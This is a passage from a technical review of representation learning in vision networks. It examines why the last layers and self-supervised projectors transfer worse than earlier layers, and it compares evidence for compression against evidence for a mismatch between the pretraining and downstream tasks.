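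The size of the drop depended on the downstream task. Probes for CIFAR-10 showed no decline. Among the other datasets, the decline was smallest on STL-10, which takes its images from ImageNet but shares nine of its ten classes with CIFAR-10. STL-10 is close to a pure distribution shift, so its small decline suggests that the tunnel reduces transfer mainly when the classes change, and less when only the images do.

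In this network, then, pretraining determined the layer at which the losses began, and the match between the tasks influenced how large they became. The losses may have begun at the same layer across tasks partly because Masarczyk and colleagues shrank all images to 32 pixels. This removes much of the fine detail that might otherwise have made some tasks favour earlier layers than others.

### More classes, larger images and public models

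Harun, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?*, suspected that the tunnel was largely a product of small images and few classes. They also objected to locating it by accuracy on the pretraining task. In one of their 17-layer networks, transfer began to fall at layer 9, but pretraining accuracy did not reach 95% of its final value until layer 14. They measured the strength of a tunnel by transfer alone:

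$$r = 100 \times \frac{a_p}{a_m},$$

where $a_m$ is the highest probe accuracy that any layer reaches on a downstream dataset and $a_p$ is the accuracy at the last hidden layer.

They trained 64 networks, most of them on 100 ImageNet classes or subsets of these, and fitted 8,604 probes. Averaging $r$ over eight downstream datasets, they found a strong tunnel (less than 80% retained) in 39 networks, a medium one (80% to 90%) in 13, a weak one (90% to 95%) in 8 and a negligible one in 4. The effect is not universal, as they say, but 60 of the 64 networks lost more than 5% of their best transfer accuracy by the last hidden layer. We cannot infer from these counts how common tunnels are in practice, because half of the networks were trained without augmentation (random changes to the training images) and many were trained on very small images.

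Comparisons that isolate one factor are more informative:

| What changed in pretraining | Average share of best transfer accuracy retained |
|---|---|
| 10, 50 or 100 classes, with 10,000 images in total | 29.6%, 68.7%, 79.6% |
| 100, 200, 500 or 700 images per class, with 100 classes | 79.6%, 74.3%, 78.0%, 77.2% |
| No augmentation, or random cropping and flipping | 64.3%, 78.4% |
| Images 32, 64, 128 or 224 pixels wide | 68.6%, 69.8%, 77.3%, 78.4% |
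| VGG-style network with 11 or 17 layers | 89.2%, 69.4% |

The number of classes had a large effect, while the number of images had hardly any. Resolution had a small effect on average, but the effect was reversed in one case. A small vision transformer trained without augmentation retained 92% with 32-pixel images and 55% with 224-pixel images. The revised hypothesis is that the extractor grows as the training data becomes more diverse, and that the tunnel disappears with enough diversity.

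Task misalignment could explain the effect of class count. A network trained on ten labels can discard most of the differences between images, while one trained on a hundred must keep many of them, which brings its task closer to other classification tasks. The effect of depth is harder to explain this way, because the 11-layer and 17-layer networks had the same pretraining and downstream tasks, yet the 17-layer networks retained 20 percentage points less.

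Harun and colleagues also probed eight public models pretrained on the full ImageNet, three supervised and five self-supervised. Six retained between 95% and 99.7% on average. The exceptions were two ResNet-50s, one supervised (82.0%) and one self-supervised (86.2%). The supervised vision transformer retained 96.2%, although it had learned the same thousand classes as the supervised ResNet-50 and faced the same downstream datasets. A mismatch between tasks is therefore not enough to make the last layer clearly worse than an earlier one, and whether it does depends on the architecture and training recipe.

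Within the supervised ResNet-50, though, the loss of accuracy varied greatly with the downstream task. The last hidden layer retained 99.8% of the best accuracy on the broad object categories of STL-10, but 73.9% on bird species and only 37.3% on a hundred models of aircraft. One would expect this pattern if the last layers had discarded differences that ImageNet's labels do not require.

The self-supervised models are weaker evidence. Harun and colleagues describe them as fine-tuned on ImageNet after pretraining, so labels may have shaped their last layers too. The probes also exclude any projector that followed the backbone in pretraining.

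### Swapping the last layers between tasks

If the last layers fit one particular task, replacing them with layers fitted to another task should hurt the network's performance. Masarczyk and colleagues tested this by training a VGG-19 on five CIFAR-10 classes and then on the other five, saving the early layers (the extractor) and the last layers (the tunnel) after each stage. On the first five classes, the first extractor scored 92.0% with the first tunnel and 92.5% with the second. They concluded that the tunnel's compression does not depend on the task.

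That would contradict the premise that late layers fit the pretraining task most closely. But the two tunnels may have been nearly identical, because the second round of training started from the first round's final weights and tunnel layers change little after the early stages of training. When the two tasks had different numbers of classes, the tunnel trained on fewer classes did poorly on the task with more.

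Harun and colleagues (2024) repeated the swap with a ResNet-18 and two halves of a 100-class ImageNet subset, and got the opposite result. With 224-pixel images, replacing the tunnel lowered accuracy from 74.4% to 54.3% on the first half and from 78.0% to 46.1% on the second. On this more varied data, the tunnel was specific to the classes it had been trained on.

### Changing the loss

Kornblith and colleagues varied the degree of compression while keeping both the pretraining images and their labels fixed. They trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet with nine different losses, eight networks for each, and measured how far the last hidden layer separated the classes:

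$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\bar d_{\text{within}}}{\bar d_{\text{total}}}.$$

Here $\bar d_{\text{within}}$ is the average cosine distance between images of the same class, and $\bar d_{\text{total}}$ is the average over all pairs of images. A value near 1 means the classes are tightly packed.

The standard loss, softmax cross-entropy, gave the lowest ImageNet accuracy (77.0%) and the lowest class separation (0.35), but its features transferred best on most of the eight downstream datasets. A variant called cosine softmax reached 77.9% on ImageNet with a separation of 0.64. On a dataset of car models, probes scored 60.3% with the standard loss and 36.7% with cosine softmax. Across the losses, the rank correlation between class separation and average transfer accuracy was −0.93.

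Losses differ in many ways besides class separation, so Kornblith and colleagues also varied a single setting, the temperature of cosine softmax:

| Temperature | ImageNet accuracy | Class separation | Accuracy on car models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 74.9% | 0.24 | 62.9% |
| 0.04 | 77.6% | 0.56 | 45.1% |
| 0.08 | 77.6% | 0.77 | 25.7% |

Raising the temperature from 0.04 to 0.08 did not improve the network's ImageNet accuracy, but its classes continued to tighten and its transfer continued to worsen. Gains in pretraining accuracy therefore don't explain the decline in transfer over this range.

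Kornblith and colleagues compared networks trained with different losses and found consistent differences in their representations only in the last third of the network. Full fine-tuning removed most of the effect of the loss on transfer. The best loss then beat the standard one by 0.2 points on average, which was not statistically significant. They attribute this to how much late layers change during fine-tuning, which is consistent with the earlier results on frozen and fine-tuned transplants.

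Kornblith and colleagues then made the downstream task match the pretraining task by discarding each network's output layer and relearning the thousand ImageNet classes from 40,000 images that the networks had not trained on. This reversed the order, with networks that had tightly packed classes doing substantially better and those trained with the standard loss doing worst. The dataset of cat and dog breeds, which includes many ImageNet classes, was an intermediate case where slightly higher separation helped a little. They describe highly separated representations as overfitted to the pretraining *classes* rather than to the training images.

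They also tested the networks on shifted images of the same ImageNet classes. The differences between loss functions were much smaller there than in transfer to new classes. Like the mild decline on STL-10, this result links the harm from compression to a mismatch in what the network has to predict.

### Supervised training with a projector

A projector gives a supervised network extra layers to compress its classes in. *Revisiting the Transferability of Supervised Pretraining* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2021) split ImageNet into 652 classes, mostly living things, for pretraining and 348 classes of man-made instruments for testing. They probed a ResNet-50 after each of its five stages. With ordinary supervised training, transfer accuracy rose up to stage 4 and fell at stage 5. MoCo v1, a self-supervised method without a projector, showed the same drop, so the drop can occur without labels.

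They then inserted a two-layer projector between the backbone and the classifier and discarded it after training. The drop at stage 5 disappeared. After 100 passes through the data (*epochs*), accuracy on the unseen classes was 63.1% with the projector and 55.9% without it. After 300 epochs, the gap was wider, at 64.1% against 54.4%. On twelve datasets from other domains, the projector raised average probe accuracy from 75.9% to 81.7%. With fine-tuning on 1,000 images, it raised accuracy by only about one point.

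Wang and colleagues measured compression by the ratio of the distance between classes to the spread within them,

$$\phi = \frac{D_{\text{inter}}}{D_{\text{intra}}}.$$

Without a projector, $\phi$ on the pretraining classes kept rising during training. Accuracy on the unseen classes rose with it until about epoch 210 and then fell. Evidently, some compression improved accuracy on the unseen classes, but further compression reduced it.

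They also proved that once $\phi$ on the pretraining data exceeds a threshold $t$, raising it further lowers $\phi$ on the downstream data. The threshold is lower when the features of the two datasets are further apart. An amount of compression that is harmless for a similar downstream task can therefore be damaging for a dissimilar one.

In one test by Wang and colleagues, most of the projector's benefit did not require much extra learning capacity, which complicates the idea that the projector takes over the specialised work of the last layers. Inserting only a normalisation step and a simple nonlinearity, with about 4,000 trainable parameters, raised accuracy on the unseen classes from 55.9% to 60.5%. A full projector with the same output width and 8.4 million parameters reached 62.5%, while a single linear layer with 4.2 million reached 56.6%. Wang and colleagues did not settle why.

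Sariyildiz (2022) found in *No Reason for No Supervision* that the design of the projector controls the balance between accuracy on the pretraining task and transfer. Better transfer does not always require lower pretraining accuracy, since one of the resulting models matched a highly optimised supervised network on ImageNet while transferring better.

### Collapse and transfer error side by side

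In their 2025 study, Harun and colleagues built networks that deliberately keep collapse out of the backbone and force it in the projector. An added loss pushed neighbouring representations in the backbone apart. The projector had fixed weights, arranged in the symmetrical pattern that class means take under neural collapse, and training never changed them. The purpose was to use the collapsed projector for recognising unfamiliar images and the backbone for transfer. After training on 100 ImageNet classes, they probed both places on eight downstream datasets:

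| Network | Place | NC1 (lower means more collapsed) | Error on pretraining task | Average transfer error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-17 | Backbone | 2.18 | 15.5% | 41.85% |
| VGG-17 | Projector | 0.39 | 12.6% | 66.36% |
| ResNet-18 | Backbone | 1.76 | 20.1% | 47.7% |
| ResNet-18 | Projector | 0.34 | 16.1% | 63.1% |
| ViT-Tiny (a small vision transformer) | Backbone | 5.77 | 33.9% | 52.6% |
| ViT-Tiny | Projector | 2.75 | 32.0% | 63.5% |

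In all three networks, the projector was more collapsed, better at the pretraining task and worse at transfer. The contrast is large partly because training was designed to push the two places compared in opposite directions. They also differ in depth and normalisation, so the table alone does not show that collapse explains the whole difference.

Compared with ordinary versions of the same networks, these backbones gave more mixed results. In VGG-17, the changes raised NC1 from 0.77 to 2.18 and cut transfer error from 49.5% to 41.9%. In ViT-Tiny, they raised NC1 from 2.47 to 5.77, but transfer error stayed at about 52.6%. Much of the gain in VGG-17 may also come from another change, the replacement of batch normalisation, which rescales activations using statistics from a batch of images. Replacing it lowered transfer error by ten points when the rest of the method stayed the same.

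Two backbones can also transfer very differently despite being about equally collapsed. The VGG-17 backbone trained with cross-entropy had an NC1 of 2.18 and a transfer error of 41.9%, while the one trained with squared error had an NC1 of 2.27 and a transfer error of 59.6%. One plausible reason is that NC1 measures how much variation remains within the pretraining classes, while transfer depends on whether that variation separates the downstream classes.

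### A rival to misalignment, or the way it acts?

The evidence for compression as a rival explanation comes from results in which transfer changed while the tasks stayed the same. Adding layers made the last hidden layer transfer worse relative to the best one. Raising the temperature of a loss harmed transfer without improving performance on the pretraining task. Two public models trained on the same thousand labels differed greatly in how much transfer performance their last layers lost. The distance between the two tasks cannot by itself predict these differences, or explain why accuracy on so many datasets started to fall at the same layer.

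Compression did no comparable harm when the pretraining and downstream tasks matched. Probes for CIFAR-10 kept their accuracy through a tunnel produced by CIFAR-10 training, and tightly packed ImageNet classes made ImageNet easier to relearn. If compression were harmful regardless of task mismatch, it should have hurt performance in these cases too. The training labels also determine what a network compresses. The last layers shrink differences between images that are irrelevant to those labels, whether or not a later task depends on them.

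The second case is stronger for supervised networks. Compression is best understood as a means by which misalignment hurts transfer. It produces the loss that the account's second premise requires, because a close fit to one set of classes can remove information that another set needs. This changes what the account can predict, since the size of the loss depends on both how much the network compresses and whether the downstream task needs what it removes. A large mismatch may do almost no harm in a network that compresses little, and the layer where the losses begin may depend more on the network and its training data than on the downstream task.

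## What self-supervised networks lose in the projector

The last layers of a classifier shrink the differences between images that are irrelevant to its labels. A self-supervised network has no labels, so the distortions applied to its training images determine which differences shrink. In SimCLR, information about anything a distortion changes, such as colour, interferes with the pretraining task, even if a later task needs that information.

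### How the contrastive loss shapes the features

SimCLR's projector computes $z = W^{(2)}\sigma(W^{(1)}h)$, where $h$ is the backbone output and $\sigma$ sets negative numbers to zero. By default, $z$ has 128 numbers. The loss for a positive pair, written as a sum, has two parts:

$$\ell_{i,j} = \underbrace{-\frac{\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_j)}{\tau}}_{\text{pulls the pair together}} + \underbrace{\log\sum_{k\neq i}\exp\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{sim}(z_i,z_k)}{\tau}\right)}_{\text{pushes other pictures away}}.$$

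A training step pushes $z_i$ away from every other picture in proportion to that picture's share of the sum, so the pictures most similar to $i$ have the largest effect. Chen and colleagues normally used batches of 4,096 photographs, so each copy had one partner and 8,190 copies of other photographs to be pushed away from.

The choice of distortions determines which features solve this task. Two crops of the same photograph usually have similar colours, and Chen and colleagues found that colour histograms alone were enough to tell images apart. A network trained only on crops could use this shortcut and learn little about objects. Distorting the colours blocks the shortcut. Raising the colour distortion from one-eighth of its default strength to full strength increased probe accuracy on ImageNet from 59.6% to 63.2%. In supervised training, where the shortcut doesn't exist, the same change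 lowered accuracy from 77.0% to 75.7%.

Being better at finding the partner does not always mean having better features. Chen and colleagues varied the temperature $\tau$ and measured both:

| Temperature | Accuracy at finding the partner | Probe accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 90.5% | 59.7% |
| 0.1 | 87.8% | 64.4% |
| 0.5 | 68.2% | 60.7% |
| 1 | 59.1% | 58.0% |

Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.1 raised both accuracies. Below 0.1, the network kept improving at the pretraining task, but its features became less useful for classification. Wang and colleagues found a similar turning point in supervised training, where compression improved performance on unseen classes up to a point and then reduced it.

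### What can still be read after the projector

Training with a nonlinear projector beat training without one by more than 10 points and training with a linear one by only about 3. A linear projector, which can only reweight and combine the numbers in $h$, therefore gave most of the benefit. Its weight matrix had few large eigenvalues, so $z$ depended mainly on a few directions in $h$. This suggests that a projector could help the backbone by concentrating the effect of the loss on those directions, which leaves the others freer to carry information that the pretraining task does not reward.

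Chen and colleagues conjectured that the nonlinear projector removes information about colour and orientation. To test this, they trained small nonlinear networks to predict, from $h$ or from $z$, which distortion an image had undergone. For this test they gave both representations 2,048 dimensions and added rotation, noise and an edge-detecting Sobel filter to the pretraining distortions.

| What to predict | Guessing | From $h$ | From $z$ |
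|---|---|---|---|
| Colour or greyscale | 80% | 99.3% | 97.4% |
| Which of four rotations | 25% | 67.6% | 25.6% |
| Original or noisy | 50% | 99.5% | 59.6% |
| Original or Sobel-filtered | 50% | 96.6% | 56.3% |

The results for rotation are the clearest. Nonlinear probes could predict it from the backbone output, but they did barely better than guessing from the projector output. The loss is therefore more than a rearrangement that defeats linear probes, although a stronger probe might still recover something. This is direct evidence for the account's third premise, that an earlier layer keeps, in a form a simple probe can use, information that the last layer has lost.

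The evidence on colour is weaker. It was still possible to tell almost perfectly from the projector output whether an image was in colour. The projector may have lost the colours of particular objects, though, since a representation could distinguish colour images from grey ones without recording that a car was red.

Losing information about the distortions doesn't explain why the projector's output $z$ does worse on ImageNet either. Knowing whether someone has added noise to a photograph of a dog does not help to name the breed. If the projector removed only this kind of information, $z$ should be about as good as the backbone output for ImageNet classification, and perhaps better when labels are scarce. The projector must therefore also make information that distinguishes the classes harder to extract.

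Bordes and colleagues looked for such a loss by training a generative model to produce images from the representation at each layer of a SimCLR network. Given the backbone's representation of a golden retriever, the model reproduced much of the original picture. From the last projector layers, it still produced dogs, but no longer consistently of the right breed. These are a few illustrative pictures rather than a measurement, but they are consistent with what the pretraining task requires. Most of the other photographs in a batch show no dog, so a network can usually match two augmented versions of a dog picture without recognising the breed.

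### The gap, layer by layer

Bordes and colleagues found the gaps of up to about 30 points in a ResNet-50 with a three-layer projector, trained on ImageNet with several self-supervised methods. They fitted linear probes at the backbone output and after each projector layer. In a vision transformer, the gap reached 20 points. Every projector layer had 2,048 units, the same as the ResNet-50 backbone output, so the ResNet-50's gap was not due to a shorter representation.

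The gap also appeared on the images used to train the probes, where overfitted probes would have scored well, so overfitting alone does not explain it. In a network trained with Barlow Twins, another self-supervised method, the gap was small at first and grew considerably after about ten epochs. The projector output therefore becomes worse mainly as training fits the network to the pretraining task.

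A supervised ResNet-50 with the same kind of projector showed the reverse order, with the last projector layer giving the best ImageNet accuracy and the backbone output doing significantly worse. Adding three layers and placing the loss on top of them is therefore not enough to make the last layer worse.

However, the ranking of layers in the supervised network depended on the downstream task. Bordes and colleagues trained another network on only 250 ImageNet classes and probed it on those classes and on several random groups of the remaining 750. The projector output was best for the training classes, but an earlier layer was best for every group of new classes. In the network trained on all of ImageNet, the second projector layer was best for Places205 (scene photographs) and CLEVR (computer-rendered scenes). The first projector layer was best for corrupted ImageNet images, where the classes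 stayed the same and only the image quality changed. Its average error was 58.0%, compared with 59.0% at the last layer and 63.3% at the backbone output.

### Where to cut a self-supervised network

Practitioners usually discard the whole projector, but this is not always the best choice. Bordes and colleagues found that in a ResNet-50 trained with SimCLR, the backbone output was best for ImageNet classification with all the labels. The first projector layer was best for classifying land use in EuroSAT satellite images, for CLEVR, and for ImageNet with 1% of the labels. The result with 1% of the labels agrees with the fine-tuning experiments on SimCLR's successor, SimCLRv2, in *Big Self-Supervised Models are Strong Semi-Supervised Learners*. In a vision transformer, the first projector layer was best even for ImageNet with all the labels.

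The best layer for a task sometimes lies before the end of the backbone. When Bordes and colleagues trained SimCLR on scenes they had rendered, the fourth and last block was best for predicting the object's rotation, but the third was best for the colour of the lamp.

The misalignment account predicts that the best layer should vary with the downstream task, but it does not explain all of this variation. ImageNet with 1% of the labels has the same pictures and classes as fully labeled ImageNet, so both match the pretraining task equally well. Yet the best layer moved closer to the loss when labels were scarce. A plausible reason is that the first projector layer has already removed some variation that a classifier would otherwise have to learn to ignore from about 13 pictures per class. With plenty of labels, the classifier can learn to ignore that variation itself and benefit from the extra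 detail in the backbone output.

EuroSAT's satellite pictures look less like the pretraining data than ImageNet photographs do, yet the best layer for them was closer to the loss. In the supervised networks that Azizpour and colleagues studied, less similar tasks generally favoured earlier layers. Recognising land use may suit SimCLR's distortions particularly well, because fields and forests remain recognisable after cropping and recolouring. Supporting this explanation would require a measure of the match that doesn't rely on knowing which layer worked best.

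### A gap that changes while the tasks stay the same

Bordes and colleagues also varied the training settings of several methods and probed the backbone output and the projector output on ImageNet. Accuracy hardly changed at the backbone output but varied widely at the projector output, where it was sometimes very low. Accuracy at the projector output was therefore a poor guide to how well the backbone would transfer.

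Some of these settings, such as SimCLR's temperature, are part of the loss, so changing them also changes the pretraining task. The learning rate is not part of the loss, yet changing it altered the projector accuracy in Barlow Twins and in BYOL, a method that trains without pushing different images apart, while the images, the loss and the downstream task stayed the same. The size of the gap therefore depends partly on how training proceeds, so a larger gap in one network than in another does not by itself show a greater mismatch between tasks.

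### Projectors in current methods

Leading methods still train with a projector. *DINOv3* (2025) describes a 6.7-billion-parameter vision transformer trained without labels on a collection that includes 1.7 billion web images. Its two main losses compare a student network's outputs with a teacher network's, with one loss for whole images and one for image patches. Each loss has its own projector, a multilayer head on top of the backbone, "allowing for some specialization of features" before the loss. This is close to what a projector does under the misalignment account.

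The public training recipe for DINOv3 has the same structure at a smaller scale. *Growing to See* (2026), which follows that recipe, uses a separate three-layer head for each of the two losses. DINOv3, like the original DINO, takes its features from the backbone. *Using Deep Learning Models Pretrained by Self-Supervised Learning for Protein Localization* (2026), which studies the original method, discards the heads after training and uses only the teacher's backbone.

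To simplify self-supervised training, *LeJEPA* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2025) removes the teacher network and several other devices that earlier methods needed to stop all images from receiving the same representation. It keeps the projector, but varying the projector's output from 64 to 1,024 numbers changed the backbone's ImageNet accuracy by less than two points, and the smallest output gave the best result in every configuration compared.

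LeJEPA's loss has a theoretical justification based on downstream tasks. Balestriero and LeCun proved that a representation should vary equally in all directions when the downstream task is unknown, and their loss pushes representations towards such a distribution. They apply the loss to the projector output, yet the backbone output transfers better. This is compatible with the proof because, for linear probes, the proof compares representations that contain the same features arranged differently, so a good arrangement cannot make up for features that the projector has lost.

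Kuang, Dagade and colleagues (2026), in *Rectified LpJEPA*, measured the gap for several methods. VICReg, one of their baselines, pulls positive pairs together while keeping the features varied and uncorrelated. Their own method, Rectified LpJEPA, modifies LeJEPA so that many of the numbers in the projector output are zero. They pretrained and probed each network on the same dataset:

| Dataset | Method | Backbone accuracy | Projector accuracy | Gap in points |
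|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | SimCLR | 66.0% | 62.0% | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | VICReg | 63.8% | 58.8% | 5.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | LeJEPA | 65.7% | 62.7% | 3.0 |
| ImageNet, 100 classes | SimCLR | 83.4% | 77.9% | 5.5 |
| ImageNet, 100 classes | VICReg | 84.2% | 78.9% | 5.3 |
| ImageNet, 100 classes | LeJEPA | 84.8% | 79.5% | 5.3 |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | VICReg | 60.5% | 46.2% | 14.3 |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | Rectified LpJEPA | 60.6% | 48.8% | 11.8 |

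On the 100-class datasets, LeJEPA's gap was similar to or slightly smaller than those of the older methods. VICReg's gap was almost three times as large on the full ImageNet as on the 100-class version. The projector may have lost the finer detail needed to distinguish a thousand classes, but the two versions also differ in the amount of pretraining data. Kuang and colleagues did not test LeJEPA on the full ImageNet. Their networks are also far smaller than DINOv3, so these figures may not hold for the largest models.

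The form of the loss function can also widen the gap. In one version of Rectified LpJEPA, about 73% of the numbers in the projector output were nonzero, and the gap on the 100-class ImageNet was 5.1 points. In a version with only about 2% nonzero, the gap was 14.2 points. As in the experiments on training settings, accuracy fell much more in the projector output (12 points) than in the backbone (about 3 points). Sparsity alone was not responsible, because a sparse variant of SimCLR with even fewer nonzero numbers had a gap of only 5.7 points.

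Demirel, Dominé and colleagues (2026) found in *λ-JEPA* that methods such as VICReg and LeJEPA keep the projector output varied but can leave the backbone output confined to relatively few directions. The projector output in these methods typically varies in more directions than the backbone output, so having fewer directions cannot explain its poorer accuracy. To keep the backbone output varied too, their method regularises it directly while retaining the projector. The method improved average transfer over LeJEPA across eight image datasets.

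### Mismatch or closeness to the loss?

Two explanations for why the projector output transfers worse than the backbone output are still hard to separate. According to the misalignment explanation, the projector output is the representation most closely fitted to the pretraining task, which differs from the downstream one. It is also closest to the loss, so a poorly suited loss or learning rate may damage it most, whatever the downstream task is. Both explanations predict that the backbone output will do better, and both allow the gap to grow during training.

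The supervised results support the mismatch explanation, since the layer closest to the loss performed best on the classes the network had learned. But supervised and SimCLR networks differ in their loss as well as in how closely their pretraining task matches classification. Cross-entropy may harm the features in nearby layers less than a contrastive loss does.

A cleaner test would keep SimCLR's loss and architecture and change only which pictures count as a positive pair, for instance by pairing pictures of the same class. If closeness to this loss is the main cause of the gap, most of the gap should remain. The misalignment account predicts that it would shrink or reverse.

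## Experiments that change how well the two tasks match

Bordes and colleagues ran this test on SimCLR. They trained a ResNet-50 with a three-layer projector on ImageNet three times, using the same loss but a different rule for choosing positive pairs:

1. two altered copies of one photograph, as in ordinary SimCLR
2. two photographs that an already trained self-supervised network places closest together, altered in the same way
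3. two photographs of the same ImageNet class, with photographs of other classes as the ones to push away

Each successive rule makes the pretraining task more like naming the object. Ordinary SimCLR works slightly against naming, because its loss pushes each photograph away from all the others in the batch, including those of the same class. In a batch of 2,048, each photograph has about two others from its own class. Nearest neighbours presumably often show the same kind of object, which removes part of this conflict. Under the third rule, the network lowers its loss by sorting photographs into the thousand ImageNet classes, which is the downstream task.

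Linear probes then measured the gap between backbone and projector on a range of datasets. With altered copies, the backbone output did better, as usual. With nearest-neighbour pairs, its advantage shrank considerably on several datasets. With same-class pairs, the gap reversed on ImageNet, where the projector output did much better whether the probe had all the labels, 10% of them or 1%. The backbone also lost its advantage on several other datasets. The projector output scored far higher on ImageNet than it did in ordinary SimCLR, so the reversal was not due only to a weaker backbone.

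The loss acted on the same layer in all three networks, so a layer's closeness to a contrastive loss is unlikely to be the main cause of the gap. This comparison is the strongest evidence for the misalignment account in self-supervised networks.

Reconstructions from each layer agree with the probes. In the network trained on same-class pairs, reconstructions preserved a dog's breed through the end of the projector, where ordinary SimCLR had lost it. These reconstructions are again a few examples rather than a measurement.

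### What else the new pairs change

Same-class pairs give the network label information, which ordinary SimCLR does not use. The labels could explain why accuracy rose, but they should also help the backbone, so they do not explain why the layer next to the loss became the better one. Nearest-neighbour pairs also narrowed the gap, without using any labels. However, a network already trained on ordinary pairs selected the neighbours, so the new network benefits from that earlier training.

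Compression is harder to rule out. Rules 2 and 3 pull different photographs together, so they probably pack groups of images more tightly than ordinary pairs do, and a linear probe separates tightly packed classes easily. However, packing helps only if the groups match the downstream classes. When Kornblith and colleagues compared loss functions, tight packing made ImageNet easier to relearn but most other datasets harder to learn. A useful control would be to pair photographs within random groups of the same size. The loss would then pack just as many photographs into each group, but the groups would be unrelated to the downstream classes.

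The gap also depends on whether the projector can discard information. Bordes and colleagues trained SimCLR with a linear projector and varied the width of its middle layer. Accuracy at the projector output dropped significantly when that layer was narrow, but the gap disappeared when it was at least as wide as the backbone output, even though the positive pairs were the ordinary ones. Much of this is expected, since a linear probe can undo any invertible linear map. Still, it means that a mismatch between the tasks produces a gap only if the projector also removes information or rearranges it in a way that a linear probe can't reverse.

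### One network, several downstream tasks

Researchers can also change the match by keeping the network fixed and varying the downstream task. In the cleanest version of this experiment, Bordes and colleagues placed 3D models of objects in computer-rendered scenes and set seven quantities at random for each picture: three angles of rotation, the colour of the floor, two angles for the position of the lamp and the colour of its light. They trained a network on labelled pictures to predict the object's rotation. Probes for rotation did best at the last layer, while probes for the lighting did best several layers earlier.

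Both sets of probes used the same kind of pictures, so distribution shift cannot explain the difference. But rotation may take more processing to detect than lighting, which directly affects the brightness of every surface. The SimCLR network for rendered scenes provides weak evidence for this, since it showed the same order for rotation and lamp colour without being trained to predict rotation. However, SimCLR's colour distortions could also produce that result. Training a second network to predict lighting would help separate the explanations. If the mismatch explanation is right, the order should reverse, with lighting easiest to read at the last layer and rotation at an earlier one.

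The experiment with 250 ImageNet classes largely avoids this problem. In that experiment, the last projector layer was best only for the classes the network had learned. The researchers chose the groups of new classes at random, so the new classes should need about as much processing as the old ones. The best layer for the new classes was the backbone output according to the paper's text, but the first projector layer according to a figure caption. Both come before the last projector layer, so the comparison between old and new classes holds either way, but we cannot determine from this experiment exactly where to cut the network.

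The corrupted-image experiment gives much weaker support for the mismatch explanation. The classes stayed the same, and the probes were trained on clean ImageNet images and tested on corrupted ones. Removing two projector layers lowered the error by only one point, and removing the third raised it by more than five. The backbone output of this supervised network was already worse on clean images, so its high error on corrupted images does not show that it is especially sensitive to corruption. Measuring that sensitivity would require comparing how much accuracy each layer loses between clean and corrupted images. In this network, at least, a change in image quality alone gave little reason to use an earlier layer.

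### A downstream task that suits the projector

If the projector output transfers badly because its pretraining task differs from classification, it should transfer better to some other downstream task. *Your Self-Supervised Projection Head Captures Object Co-Occurrence Statistics* (Aubret, Triesch and Teulière, 2026) found such a task by looking at what random cropping does. One crop of a dining scene may show a fork and another a plate of food, and the loss then pulls the representations of forks and food together. When a trained classifier labeled a million pairs of crops from ImageNet, the two crops appeared to show different things in about 15% of pairs.

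They tested whether networks learn from such pairs which objects tend to appear together. They cut objects out of photographs so that the background could not reveal the setting. For each layer, they averaged the representations of all pictures of each kind of object and computed the cosine similarity between every two kinds. They used Kendall's rank correlation to compare these similarities with how often the two kinds appear together in COCO, a large collection of annotated everyday scenes. This correlation is 1 when two rankings agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated.

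They also compared each layer with about four million human choices of the odd one out among three objects. As a check, they measured how often a picture was closer to another picture of the same kind of object than to pictures of other kinds. The results for five networks pretrained on ImageNet were:

| Network | Objects appearing together: backbone | Best projector layer | Human similarity: backbone | Best projector layer | Recognising the object: backbone | Last projector layer |
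|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo v3, ResNet-50 | 0.015 | 0.137 | 0.178 | 0.198 | 90.0% | 78.6% |
| BYOL, ResNet-50 | 0.035 | 0.223 | 0.183 | 0.227 | 89.9% | 71.7% |
| VICReg, ResNet-50 | 0.026 | 0.168 | 0.177 | 0.235 | 87.4% | 72.8% |
| MoCo v3, vision transformer | 0.065 | 0.148 | 0.181 | 0.229 | 89.7% | 85.0% |
| DINO, vision transformer | 0.090 | 0.334 | 0.305 | 0.311 | 92.9% | 86.0% |

The projectors that did worse at recognising objects did better at capturing which objects belong together. This is hard to explain if the layers near the loss are merely damaged, because the damage would have to remove what distinguishes a fork from a spoon while preserving, or even strengthening, what links both to a kitchen. The pretraining task gives a reason for this, since its loss sometimes rewards placing objects from the same scene close together.

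The comparison favours the projector somewhat, since it takes the best of several projector layers but only one backbone layer. That could explain DINO's tiny advantage in human similarity, but is unlikely to explain a rise from 0.035 to 0.223. The differences were smaller when Aubret and colleagues used about a thousand kinds of object from another collection, LVIS. DINO's correlation rose only from 0.398 to 0.433, and BYOL's backbone did slightly better than its projector.

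The projector's final linear layer is a problem for the simplest version of the misalignment account. It lies closest to the loss, so it should fit the pretraining task best, but it generally captured co-occurrence poorly. On the COCO data, the correlation in the last part of the projector fell to −0.049 in BYOL and −0.034 in VICReg. When the researchers trained networks with longer projectors, the best layer tended to be deeper but still came before the last one. One possible reason is that co-occurrence matches only part of the pretraining task. Most pairs of crops show the same thing, and the loss also rewards the network for recognising that they came from one particular photograph. Another possible reason is that the layer next to the loss has a disadvantage unrelated to the match between tasks.

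### A worse match that improved the backbone

Aubret and colleagues also changed the positive pairs in a way that seems to make pretraining match object recognition less well. They randomly grouped the ImageNet classes, so boats and elephants might share a group. During pretraining, with probability $p_c$, they replaced the second picture of a pair with one from a different class in the same group. They did this for SimCLR and DINO and measured ImageNet accuracy with a linear probe.

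With 300 groups and $p_c = 0.3$, accuracy rose by up to 5.52% over training without such groups. Accuracy fell at higher values of $p_c$, and DINO's training broke down at 0.7 and 0.9. A pairing rule can therefore mix classes and still improve the backbone, so we can't predict how well a backbone will transfer just by checking whether each positive pair shows the same class.

The researchers attribute the gain to co-occurrence, but label information may also have contributed. With 300 groups, each contains only three or four classes. If the loss keeps pulling pictures of boats towards pictures of elephants, it also pulls the boats towards one another, so the pairs provide indirect information about which pictures share a class. Consistent with this, accuracy improved as the number of groups rose and each group held fewer classes. The experiment measured only final classification accuracy,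 so it doesn't show what happened to the backbone–projector gap.

### Fine-tuning and probing again

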